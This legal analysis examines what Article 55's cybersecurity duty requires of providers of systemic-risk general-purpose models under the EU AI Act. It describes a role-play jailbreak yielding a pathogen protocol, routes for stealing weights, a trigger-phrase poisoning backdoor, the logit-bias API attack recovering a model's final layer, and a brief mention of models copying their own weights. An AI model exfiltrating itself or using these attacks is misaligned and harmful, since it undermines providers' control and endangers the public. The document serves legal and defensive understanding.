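# What counts as cybersecurity protection for general-purpose AI models under Article 55 of the EU AI Act

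## The duty, whom it binds and how it is interpreted

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as border control, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. These are broadly capable models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on which other companies build products. Article 55 puts four extra duties on the companies behind the most capable of these models, including a duty to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define that phrase, and its scope is open to argument.

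Suppose a man with an ordinary paid account uses role-play to get a frontier model to give him a workable protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen, which its developer had trained it to refuse. An input that does this is called a jailbreak. He did not steal a password or break into a server. Is this a cybersecurity failure, a safety failure or both?

When an adversary uses a hostile input to defeat a model's protective measure, the failure can be classed as a matter of safety or of cybersecurity. The argument for safety is that the computers did what their engineers built them to do, and only the model's behaviour was wrong. Others can argue for cybersecurity because a great many attacks on ordinary software work the same way. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, gives the cybersecurity view some support, since it lists circumvention of safety measures among the things cybersecurity protection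 should take into account.

The man could instead get hold of an engineer's login, copy the model and retrain it at home until it stops refusing. He would end up with the same protocol, but almost everyone would agree that cybersecurity failed in this case. So we can't tell from the harm alone which kind of failure occurred.

### The four duties

Article 55(1), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, obliges providers to do the following:

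- (a) Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, which means attacking the model on purpose to find out where it fails, and documenting the results.
- (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. This is the risk-mitigation duty.
- (c) Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.
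- (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is the cybersecurity duty.

The Act defines two of the terms in this list elsewhere. Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and services that others build on the model. A reliable method for getting pathogen protocols out of a model with hundreds of millions of users plausibly poses such a risk.

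Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. By that definition, a theft becomes a serious incident only when it leads to one of those harms.

The provider owes all four duties at once, and a single event can involve several of them. The role-play case plainly concerns the testing in (a) and the mitigation in (b), and it would concern (c) if someone fell ill. The opening question therefore matters a little less, because a provider whose model gives out pathogen protocols had a duty to work against that under (b), whatever "cybersecurity" means. The remaining dispute is whether the provider also owed something under (d), which has its own standard ("adequate") and which a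 provider can breach separately.

### Who owes them

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. Placing on the market means making the model available in the Union for the first time. A person who prompts a model with a role-play has no duty under Article 55, and neither does a start-up that merely builds a chatbot on someone else's model. A cloud company that rents out the servers isn't the provider either, although the servers may well be part of the infrastructure that the provider must ensure is protected.

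Only models "with systemic risk" trigger Article 55. A model falls into that class if it has high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(2) contains a presumption that it does when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications that computers perform. For a sense of scale, a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then need

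6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

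A provider's location and business model make little difference to whether Article 55 applies. Providers established outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it, who has to verify that the provider has met its Article 55 obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these obligations also cover open-source models with systemic risk. Building a model into a product does not remove them either, since *Recital 114* of the Act says they should apply whether the model stands alone or is part of a system.

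It is less clear whether the duty covers a finished model that has not been released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, and a developer becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. Yet the risk-mitigation duty expressly extends to risks that stem from development. A company with one model on the market and a stronger one on its internal servers is certainly bound for the first, but there are reasonable arguments both ways about the second.

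### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output is good, and most of what the provider paid for ends up in them. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Anyone who has the file, knows the model's architecture and has enough suitable computers can run the model without the provider.

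A provider cannot cancel stolen model weights the way a bank cancels a lost password. The thief can run the copy without contacting the provider, so the provider cannot close an account or read usage logs. The copy also runs without the filters on the provider's servers, and refusals trained into the model can be trained out for far less than the original training cost. Recovering the stolen drive does not solve the problem if someone has copied it. The stolen model also keeps all its capabilities after the provider builds a better one.

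A provider can do more about a jailbreak than about stolen weights. It can't retrieve a protocol that the user has already saved, but it can close his account, search its logs for others using the same trick, add a filter and retrain the model. This difference is a fair reason for the Act to have a separate security duty. Recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out below the article, also lists weights first among the things to secure. Neither point means that the duty protects only weights.

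### Which texts bind

Four kinds of text, which carry very different weight, help establish what Article 55(1)(d) covers: the article itself, the recitals, a code of practice and, in principle, technical standards.

Article 55 is binding law. A recital is part of the preamble, where the legislators explain their reasons. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the leading case on recitals, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and can't justify departing from the actual provisions. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over inseminating cows with imported semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that the Swedish authorities considered genetically defective. An EU directive stopped member states from refusing bulls that another member state had accepted after the prescribed tests, but one of its recitals mentioned that breeders must avoid "any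 impairment of the pedigree". The Swedish court asked whether this allowed a national exception, and the Court of Justice answered that it did not.

Seven years later, in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the European Court of Justice repeated the *Nilsson* rule and added that nobody may use a recital to interpret provisions "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". German customs had demanded the return of an export refund on cheese meant for processing, because a recital described the refunds as calculated for cheese that people eat directly.

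Recitals still matter a good deal within those limits. The British government's explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018) say that EU law is ordinarily read by starting with the meaning of the words and, if they are ambiguous, looking at the recitals, among other things, to establish the purpose. "Cybersecurity protection" has a clear central meaning but is ambiguous at the margins, where a recital can help interpret it.

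For the role-play case, the first question is therefore whether "cybersecurity protection" for a model can, in any natural sense, include stopping a user from talking it out of a refusal. If it can, Recital 115 is good evidence that the legislators wanted this included. Otherwise, the recital's mention of circumvention doesn't create the duty by itself.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ranks lower still as a source of law, though it is the most detailed guide providers have. Following it is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that follows every measure could still be in breach of Article 55.

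The Code's Safety and Security chapter separates safety mitigations (Commitment 5) from security mitigations (Commitment 6). Safety mitigations, such as refusal training, filters and staged access, control what the model does and for whom. Security mitigations guard against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. At first sight, the role-play falls under Commitment 5 and the copied weights under Commitment 6. This separation is useful evidence of how the drafters divided the problem, but the Code is voluntary and can't narrow or widen a duty in the Act.

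A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standardisation body adopts at the Commission's request, would carry more legal weight than a code. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers the duty. The authorities would then have to show that the provider still fell short. Nothing in the legislation of July 2026 indicates that such a standard exists for these models. Article 55(2) still lets providers rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published", and the new standardisation work that the legislators told the Commission to request concerns high-risk AI systems, which a different chapter of the Act covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

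### The 2026 amendments and the timetable

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 55 unchanged. Its only change to Chapter V was to Article 56(6), where it removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union by approving it through an implementing act. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity.

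Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. According to Recital 41, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with authorised representatives, apparently in error for Article 55(2). Under the *Nilsson* rule, the recital could not override the article if the two conflicted. They probably don't conflict, since the opening words of Article 55(2) allow providers to rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and do not mention approval.

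The legislators confirmed that high-risk AI systems meeting the conditions of a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products also satisfy the Act's cybersecurity requirements for such systems, but they made no similar link for Article 55. They also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems lack reasonable safeguards. In explaining that ban, they treated refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters as "technical safety measures" and expected providers to correct circumvention of them. This wording only weakly supports the view that jailbreaks fall outside cybersecurity. The passage concerns a different article and AI systems in general, and calling something a safety measure doesn't settle whether defending it is a security task.

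The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If the model in the role-play case was released in September 2025, its provider has owed all four duties since its release, and the Commission can now enforce them. If it was released in March 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to comply.

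## What the words of Article 55 and Recital 115 cover

EU lawyers have three usual ways of reading a disputed provision. They can take the ordinary meaning of its words (literal interpretation), look at the surrounding text and related laws (systematic interpretation), or start from its purpose (teleological interpretation). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how providers should divide responsibility for risk, uses all three. It also relies on the general principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the idea that a provision should have some practical effect.

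The same tools can be used to interpret the cybersecurity duty, but they don't all support the same reading. This problem is common in Chapter V. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

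### What EU law means by "cybersecurity"

Article 3 of the AI Act, as adopted, defined 68 terms, but "cybersecurity" was not one of them. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, did not add a definition of it. The changes to Article 3 concern only the term "safety component" and two categories of smaller company.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 (Regulation 2019/881), which gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, its mandate, is the obvious alternative source for a definition. Article 2 of that law defines cybersecurity as "the activities necessary to protect network and information systems", their users and other people whom cyber threats affect. A cyber threat is any "circumstance, event or action" that could harm those systems or people. It doesn't have to be intentional, so a flood in a data centre or a mistyped command can be a cyber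 threat. The definition of cybersecurity also covers protecting model weights on a server, because network and information systems include the digital data that the machines store and process.

NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, adopts the same definition and adds one for the security of a system. That security is the system's ability to resist, at a given level of confidence, events that compromise four properties of its data or services. For a model, they mean roughly this:

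- Availability: customers can reach the model when they need it. An attacker who floods the servers with traffic takes this away.
- Authenticity: the model is what it purports to be. Someone who passes off a doctored copy as the official release destroys this.
- Integrity: nobody has altered the weights, the code or the training data without permission.
- Confidentiality: only people with permission can read the weights.

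The man who copied the weights with an engineer's login clearly breached confidentiality. The man who used the role-play is harder to classify. He did not read or change the weights, the model was genuine, and the service kept running. He arguably compromised the integrity of the service, since the provider offers a model that refuses such requests. On that reading, however, a teenager who gets a chatbot to swear against its instructions also commits a trivial breach of cybersecurity, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. The case would be different if the role-play made the model reveal another customer's files, because that would breach the files' confidentiality.

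Article 55 doesn't refer to either law, but their definitions are probably the right starting point. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. It would be odd if "cybersecurity" had an unrelated meaning in Article 55. In 2026, the legislators added a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the law on digital products, which also uses the Cybersecurity Act's definition. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) draws on that definition too.

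That definition may not last, because the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026 (Sheridan, 2026, *Strengthening Europe's digital defenses*). According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the new regulation would repeal the 2019 law and cover ENISA's mandate, certification and the security of technology supply chains. The 2019 definition remains law until the Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement. Article 55 doesn't cite that definition, so a new one would not automatically change the article, though a court would probably take the new definition into account.

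### Protection for what?

"Adequate" sets how good the protection has to be, and the rest of the clause determines what has to be protected. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, point (d) requires protection "for" the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". Read literally, this means protecting the model itself, whereas the risk-mitigation duty in point (b) concerns harm the model could cause to the public and the market.

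This counts against treating the role-play as a breach of (d), because the pathogen protocol endangers people but leaves the model unchanged. The argument isn't conclusive, though. The provider built the refusals into the model, and protecting a model can include protecting the way it works.

The thief got in through an engineer's account. Accounts are neither models nor physical infrastructure, and nor is the software that connects the two. Article 55 doesn't mention accounts or this software, but under the principle of *effet utile* both fall under the duty as means of protecting the model. A provider that guards the building and encrypts the weights, but lets anyone log in as an engineer, has not protected the model in any practical sense.

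### Recital 115, phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Recital 115* has five sentences, and the wording has not changed since adoption, according to Holistic AI's *Recital 115*. The first two sentences cover risk mitigation and serious incidents. The recital then introduces cybersecurity with the word "Furthermore", which suggests that the drafters saw it as an additional subject rather than as part of risk mitigation.

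Recital 115 calls for protecting the model and its physical infrastructure, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". The commas leave it unclear whether "if appropriate" limits the infrastructure or the lifecycle, but it makes more sense as a limit on the lifecycle. If it limited the infrastructure, a provider might say that protecting its servers was optional, yet Article 55 includes the infrastructure without any condition, and a recital can't add one.

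The mention of the lifecycle extends protection to the periods before release and after withdrawal, though it is uncertain how far the duty reaches before release. A half-trained model can be worth stealing, and so can a model that the provider withdrew two years ago and left on a backup drive. The words "if appropriate" remove the need for protection that would be pointless. For example, a provider that has published an open model's weights can no longer keep them secret, but it can still protect the official download against tampering.

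The words "related to systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks" introduce the recital's sentence listing the threats, and narrow it. If a faulty cooling system takes a model offline for a week, the model loses availability without any attack or misuse. Preventing such an outage is arguably part of the duty under Article 55 alone, but the recital's sentence doesn't cover it. Since the recital cannot narrow the article, the best reading is that these words only limit where the provider has to consider the listed threats, and leave the rest of the cybersecurity duty unchanged.

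The phrase "malicious use" also widens the recital's sentence by connecting cybersecurity with bad things that people do with a model, whereas traditional definitions are about attacks on systems. This gives some support to including the role-play, but it also fits the narrower idea that weights need guarding because a thief could use them maliciously.

Recital 115 says that cybersecurity protection should "duly consider" certain threats, which in practice means that the provider has to consider them. Considering a threat is less than preventing it. If a provider assessed the danger of accidental leakage and took sensible steps, a later leak doesn't show that it ignored the recital. But a provider that has never asked whether its staff might upload a model to the wrong place hasn't duly considered accidental leakage, however good its firewalls are.

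**The list of threats.** The recital lists six events, and they overlap a good deal. The examples below are constructed.

| Event in Recital 115 | Example | Property compromised | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental model leakage | An engineer uploads the weights to a public folder by mistake | Confidentiality | No |
| Unauthorised release | An employee publishes the weights without the company's approval | Confidentiality | Usually |
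| Circumvention of safety measures | A user gets a pathogen protocol through role-play | Integrity at most, and open to dispute | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Hackers alter the training data | Integrity | Yes |
| Unauthorised access | A former contractor opens the weight store with an old password | Confidentiality, possibly integrity | Usually |
| Model theft | A spy copies the weights | Confidentiality | Yes |

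Copying the weights in the engineer's-login case would count as a cyberattack, unauthorised access and theft, so the entries overlap. Circumvention is the only entry that doesn't clearly compromise any of the four properties, at least if it refers to jailbreaks and not to getting round the controls on the weights.

The list is worded unevenly. Providers should consider leakage, releases and circumvention, and also "defence against" cyberattacks, unauthorised access or theft. This clumsy wording is too weak a basis for arguing that providers have to defend against hackers but need only think about jailbreaks. By the same reasoning, they would not have to defend against leaks, which can do exactly the same damage as theft.

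### Why an accident is in the list

It is unclear why accidental leakage comes first in a list that is supposed to concern risks associated with malicious use or attacks, since an accident is neither.

If the filter took priority, a leak would matter only if an attacker caused it. Such a leak would not be an accident, so the word "accidental" would have no effect. The mismatch could instead be the result of hasty drafting, but ignoring it for that reason should be a last resort.

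A better explanation is that "associated with malicious use" can describe the risk that follows a leak, not the cause of the leak. For example, an engineer might put the weights in a public folder by mistake, and a stranger might then download them, train out the refusals and use the model to plan an attack. The systemic risk comes from the planned attack, even though the leak was accidental. This reading leaves no word redundant, and it fits the Cybersecurity Act, under which a cyber threat can be an accident.

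In practice, this also means that the filter depends on whether someone could do serious harm with what got out. If an engineer accidentally republishes weights that the provider has already released to everyone, the mistake creates hardly any new risk.

### Weights, algorithms, servers and data sets

The last sentence of Recital 115 lists four kinds of asset that providers could secure to make protection easier: model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Weights are the core of the model and servers are physical infrastructure, so Article 55 already covers both. "Algorithms" presumably includes the code and methods that the provider uses to train and run the model, and data sets are the material that the model is trained on. Neither is, strictly speaking, the model or its physical infrastructure, so it is less clear that Article 55 covers them.

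An intruder in a provider's data store might add thousands of doctored documents to the training data, so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. Preventing this falls under Article 55 on any sensible reading, because it compromises the model. An intruder who only copies the training data takes something valuable but leaves the model unharmed. The theft may still matter if the data helps someone build or attack the model. Otherwise it is hard to see a breach of point (d), since the recital can't add data sets to the article as things to protect for their own sake.

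The recital also gives examples of measures, including operational security, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions and controls on digital and physical access, all of which are familiar parts of information security. The list doesn't include refusal training or output filters, and a provider could put every listed measure in place without making the role-play any harder. I think this is among the better textual arguments for a narrow duty.

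 Its weakness is that the sentence contains "could" and "such as", so the examples are not a complete list.

### Article 15 and its list of attacks

High-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or supports a medical diagnosis, have their own cybersecurity rule. Article 15 of the Act requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which is the ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity, covered in paragraph 5, is the ability to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance.

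Paragraph 5 also requires providers to address problems specific to AI where appropriate. These include data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The recitals also treat robustness and cybersecurity separately. Recital 66, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces with Article 15, lists them as separate requirements. Under Recital 77, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system can meet the cybersecurity requirements by complying with the law on digital products, but this is "without prejudice" to the requirements on robustness and accuracy. Recital 75 links robustness to limits in the system or its environment, while Recital 76 links cybersecurity to malicious third parties and gives data poisoning and adversarial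 attacks as examples. Under the same site's text of Recital 76, providers should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account, so cybersecurity includes ordinary IT security but is not limited to it.

Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness, which deals with unintentional causes of failure, from cybersecurity, which deals with deliberate ones. Hospital software that misses a tumour because the scan is blurred has a robustness problem, but if it misses the tumour because someone altered a few pixels to fool it, the problem is cybersecurity, even though the software fails in much the same way. Machine-learning researchers would usually call both robustness problems, and the second a problem of "adversarial robustness". The intention test works well for Article 15, but it can't be applied unchanged to Article 55, because Recital 115 puts accidental leaks under cybersecurity.

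Article 55 has no list like the one in Article 15(5), which includes hostile inputs. A provider could argue that the legislators knew how to include hostile inputs and chose not to in Article 55. The counterargument is that a word normally keeps its meaning throughout a law, so cybersecurity covers hostile inputs in both articles.

This argument makes no difference for most of the listed attacks. Article 55 covers both poisoning and confidentiality attacks under the general EU definition of cybersecurity, because poisoning compromises the model's integrity and confidentiality attacks compromise its confidentiality. The absence of a list in Article 55 matters only for inputs that make a model misbehave without affecting its weights or data.

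The structure of Article 55 somewhat favours the provider on hostile inputs. Point (a) treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, as does Recital 114 in the version the European Commission publishes. This suggests that the legislators considered hostile inputs and dealt with them outside point (d). Still, a duty to look for weaknesses is compatible with a separate duty to protect against them. It is also harder to define a mistake for a general-purpose model than for a diagnostic system, which has a defined job. A general-purpose model that writes out a pathogen protocol may have made no factual mistake.

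Jugel (2025), an AI Office official, took a broad view of cybersecurity in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a set of slides for an ENISA webinar. She wrote that it is "not just security of IT infrastructure" and listed resilience against adversarial attacks among the requirements for high-risk systems. Her slide on general-purpose models mentions transparency and risk management, but not cybersecurity. The slides aren't binding and give little help with Article 55.

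### How the phrase got into the Act

The drafting history shows that the legislators could have treated attacks as a matter of robustness or of cybersecurity. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 White Paper still dealt with attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's April 2021 proposal gave cybersecurity its own paragraph in Article 15, which already covered data poisoning and adversarial examples. The proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models.

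The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council wanted general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses to meet the high-risk requirements, with adaptations that the Commission would work out. Article 15, with its list of attacks, would then have applied to those systems. The Parliament instead wrote a new article on "foundation models" that would have required developers to achieve appropriate levels of several qualities, including "safety and cybersecurity", throughout the model's lifecycle.

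The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the provisional text of early 2024 replaced both versions. It contained the present cybersecurity duty as Article 52d, which later became Article 55. It dropped the Council's link to Article 15 and the Parliament's general requirement of safety. In their place, it set duties to evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks, alongside the cybersecurity duty.

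The loss of the link to Article 15 is weak evidence that the negotiators decided to leave out adversarial examples. They replaced the whole scheme for general-purpose models, and the published texts give no reason for this particular change. They may have expected a code of practice to supply the detail. The Parliament's version is slightly better evidence because its drafters listed safety and cybersecurity as different qualities, although the two can overlap.

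### What purpose adds

Recital 114 says these providers' duties aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. A purposive reading could therefore start from the harm. If the purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, it shouldn't matter much whether someone gets a dangerous protocol by stealing the model's weights or by using a fictional story to get the model to provide it.

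But point (b) already serves that purpose, so a narrow reading of (d) leaves no gap in the Act. A narrow reading doesn't make (d) redundant either, because (d) still singles out the model and its infrastructure for protection and sets a standard for that protection.

Legal certainty also favours caution. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies should be able to tell in advance what could expose them to a fine. It is clear from Article 55 that a provider must guard its weights, but less clear that a customer's role-play prompt could put the provider in breach of a cybersecurity rule. Providers do have some warning, however, because Recital 115 lists circumvention of safety measures, and the maximum fine is the same for a breach of Article 55(1)(b).

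## Model theft: stolen weights and copies made through the interface

Hardly anyone would dispute that copying a model's weights without permission is model theft, or that preventing it is part of the cybersecurity duty. This applies whether the thief is an outsider or works for the provider. RAND, an American research institute, described the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

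The concept of model theft is harder to apply when nobody accesses the weight file. A customer can work out some of a model's weights by sending it well-chosen queries, and a competitor can train a new model on the original's answers. Researchers call both "stealing", but they may not both count as theft under the AI Act.

### Routes to the weights

The RAND report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack. According to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, they fall into nine categories, which include running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. The report estimates how feasible each method is for each kind of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Measure 7.3 of the Code cites the report as an example of guidance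 that providers can compare their security with.

For the purpose of interpreting Article 55, it is enough to distinguish four broad routes:

- Network intrusion: an attacker exploits a software flaw or logs in with a stolen password, then moves through the company's network to a machine that stores or runs the model.
- Insiders: an employee or contractor who can already reach the weights copies them, for money, out of anger or on behalf of a government.
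- Physical access: someone removes a drive from a data centre or connects a device to a server.
- Suppliers: the attacker compromises a company whose software, hardware or staff the provider relies on.

An attack can combine several of these routes. For example, a spy might bribe an employee to install software that lets a team abroad into the network. Each route can end with a copy of the weights outside the provider's control, so the cybersecurity duty covers them all. The routes need different controls, though, because a measure that blocks one often does nothing about the others.

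### What the Code requires around the weights

Appendix 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists security mitigations for signatories, who may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They may also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

Appendix 4.1 lists general IT security measures that a bank or a hospital would also take, and they mostly address network intrusion. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. A "zero trust" network checks every request, even from inside the company, so an attacker who takes over one laptop can't simply move on to the stored weights. Email filters catch some of the messages that trick staff into giving away passwords. Rules on removable media make it harder to bring in malware on a USB stick,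 and regular updates fix known software flaws.

Appendix 4.2 protects the weights themselves, as long as the provider has not published them. Apart from limits on physical access to the machines, it contains these controls:

- A secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights. Engineers make copies for backups, for testing and for running the model in several data centres, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. The registry doesn't block any route by itself, but a provider can't guard a copy that it has forgotten.
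- Access management on those devices, with an alert when someone copies weights to a device that the company doesn't manage. This works against insiders and against outsiders using an insider's account.
- Encryption in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security. Someone who steals a drive or taps a cable gets an unreadable file. Guessing a key of that length is hopeless, so the thief has to steal the key as well. Providers therefore have to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that makes them hard to extract.
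- Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory. In normal operation a computer needs readable weights to run the model. Temporary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, which leaves no readable copy on a disk for an intruder to find later.
- Confidential computing, "as appropriate". The processor keeps the readable weights in a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't inspect, and proves cryptographically which software is running there. This helps against a dishonest cloud supplier, and against an intruder who has taken control of the rest of the server.

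Appendix 4.3 requires the provider to explicitly authorise every person and program that can reach the weights while the model is in use, and to check these authorisations at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool must also review the software used for this access for flaws that could leak data. Appendix 4 doesn't specifically mention compromised software suppliers, but these reviews are probably the most useful control against them.

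Appendix 4.3 also suggests limiting how fast data can leave. At ten gigabytes per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte weight file in 100 seconds. If the provider limits the connection to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than eleven days, and the security team has a fair chance of noticing. Ordinary customers would hardly notice such a limit on a single connection, because a long written answer takes up only a few kilobytes.

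These controls would have given the provider several chances to stop the man who got hold of an engineer's login. Multi-factor authentication might have kept him out. If he had also stolen the engineer's phone, he could have reached the weights only if the engineer was on the list of people who needed access. Even then, trying to copy the file to his own machine would have set off an alert. Encryption would have helped least in this last case, because the system would have taken him for an authorised user and decrypted the weights.

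### Insiders

An authorised employee poses the same problem without needing a stolen login. The Code's glossary definition of insider threats covers senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get themselves hired, as well as accidental leaks and models that copy their own weights. Signatories must account for insiders when they set their Security Goal, so they can't choose to protect their models only against outsiders.

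Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unpublished weights. These checks are meant to keep out people who apply for a job in order to steal. They do much less to stop someone who joins in good faith and later decides to steal. For that risk, the provider has to rely on colleagues trained to recognise and report warning signs, and on the limits on how many people have direct access, required by Appendix 4.3. Appendix 4.5 adds periodic integrity testing of staff.

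Insiders can also steal valuable things other than the model. In October 2026, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device might have captured business plans or research secrets. That would not be model theft unless the recordings helped someone gain access to the model.

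### Recovering weights through the public interface

In a conventional theft, the thief gets past some barrier protecting the weights. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could obtain some of the weights of OpenAI's models by sending ordinary queries through the API, the interface that lets customers' programs send requests to a model.

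Their attack uses the way a language model chooses its next token. The model first turns the prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer then multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, **W**, to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = **W** × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens to choose from, while a hidden state typically has a few thousand numbers. As a result, the scores vary in far fewer independent ways than their number suggests. In a toy model with five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each query produces five scores, but they are always a mixture of the same two columns of weights. An attacker who has two independent sets of scores can combine them to produce every later set, and can therefore tell that the hidden state has two numbers.

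In the real attack, the attacker sends more than *h* random prompts, where *h* is the model's width, and puts the scores into a table. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then counts the table's independent components, and that number is *h*. The same calculation also yields the model's last layer, except that its columns are mixed together by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. When the researchers checked the method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of components stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

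Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers added a large bonus to four tokens at a time, so that those four and a reference token made up the top five. They then subtracted the bonus to compare the original scores, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

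Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada model for about $4 and that of babbage for $12. For two versions of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but didn't do so, to protect the weights. OpenAI had agreed to the experiment and confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

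One layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, another open model the researchers tested, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, because those layers are not linear. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

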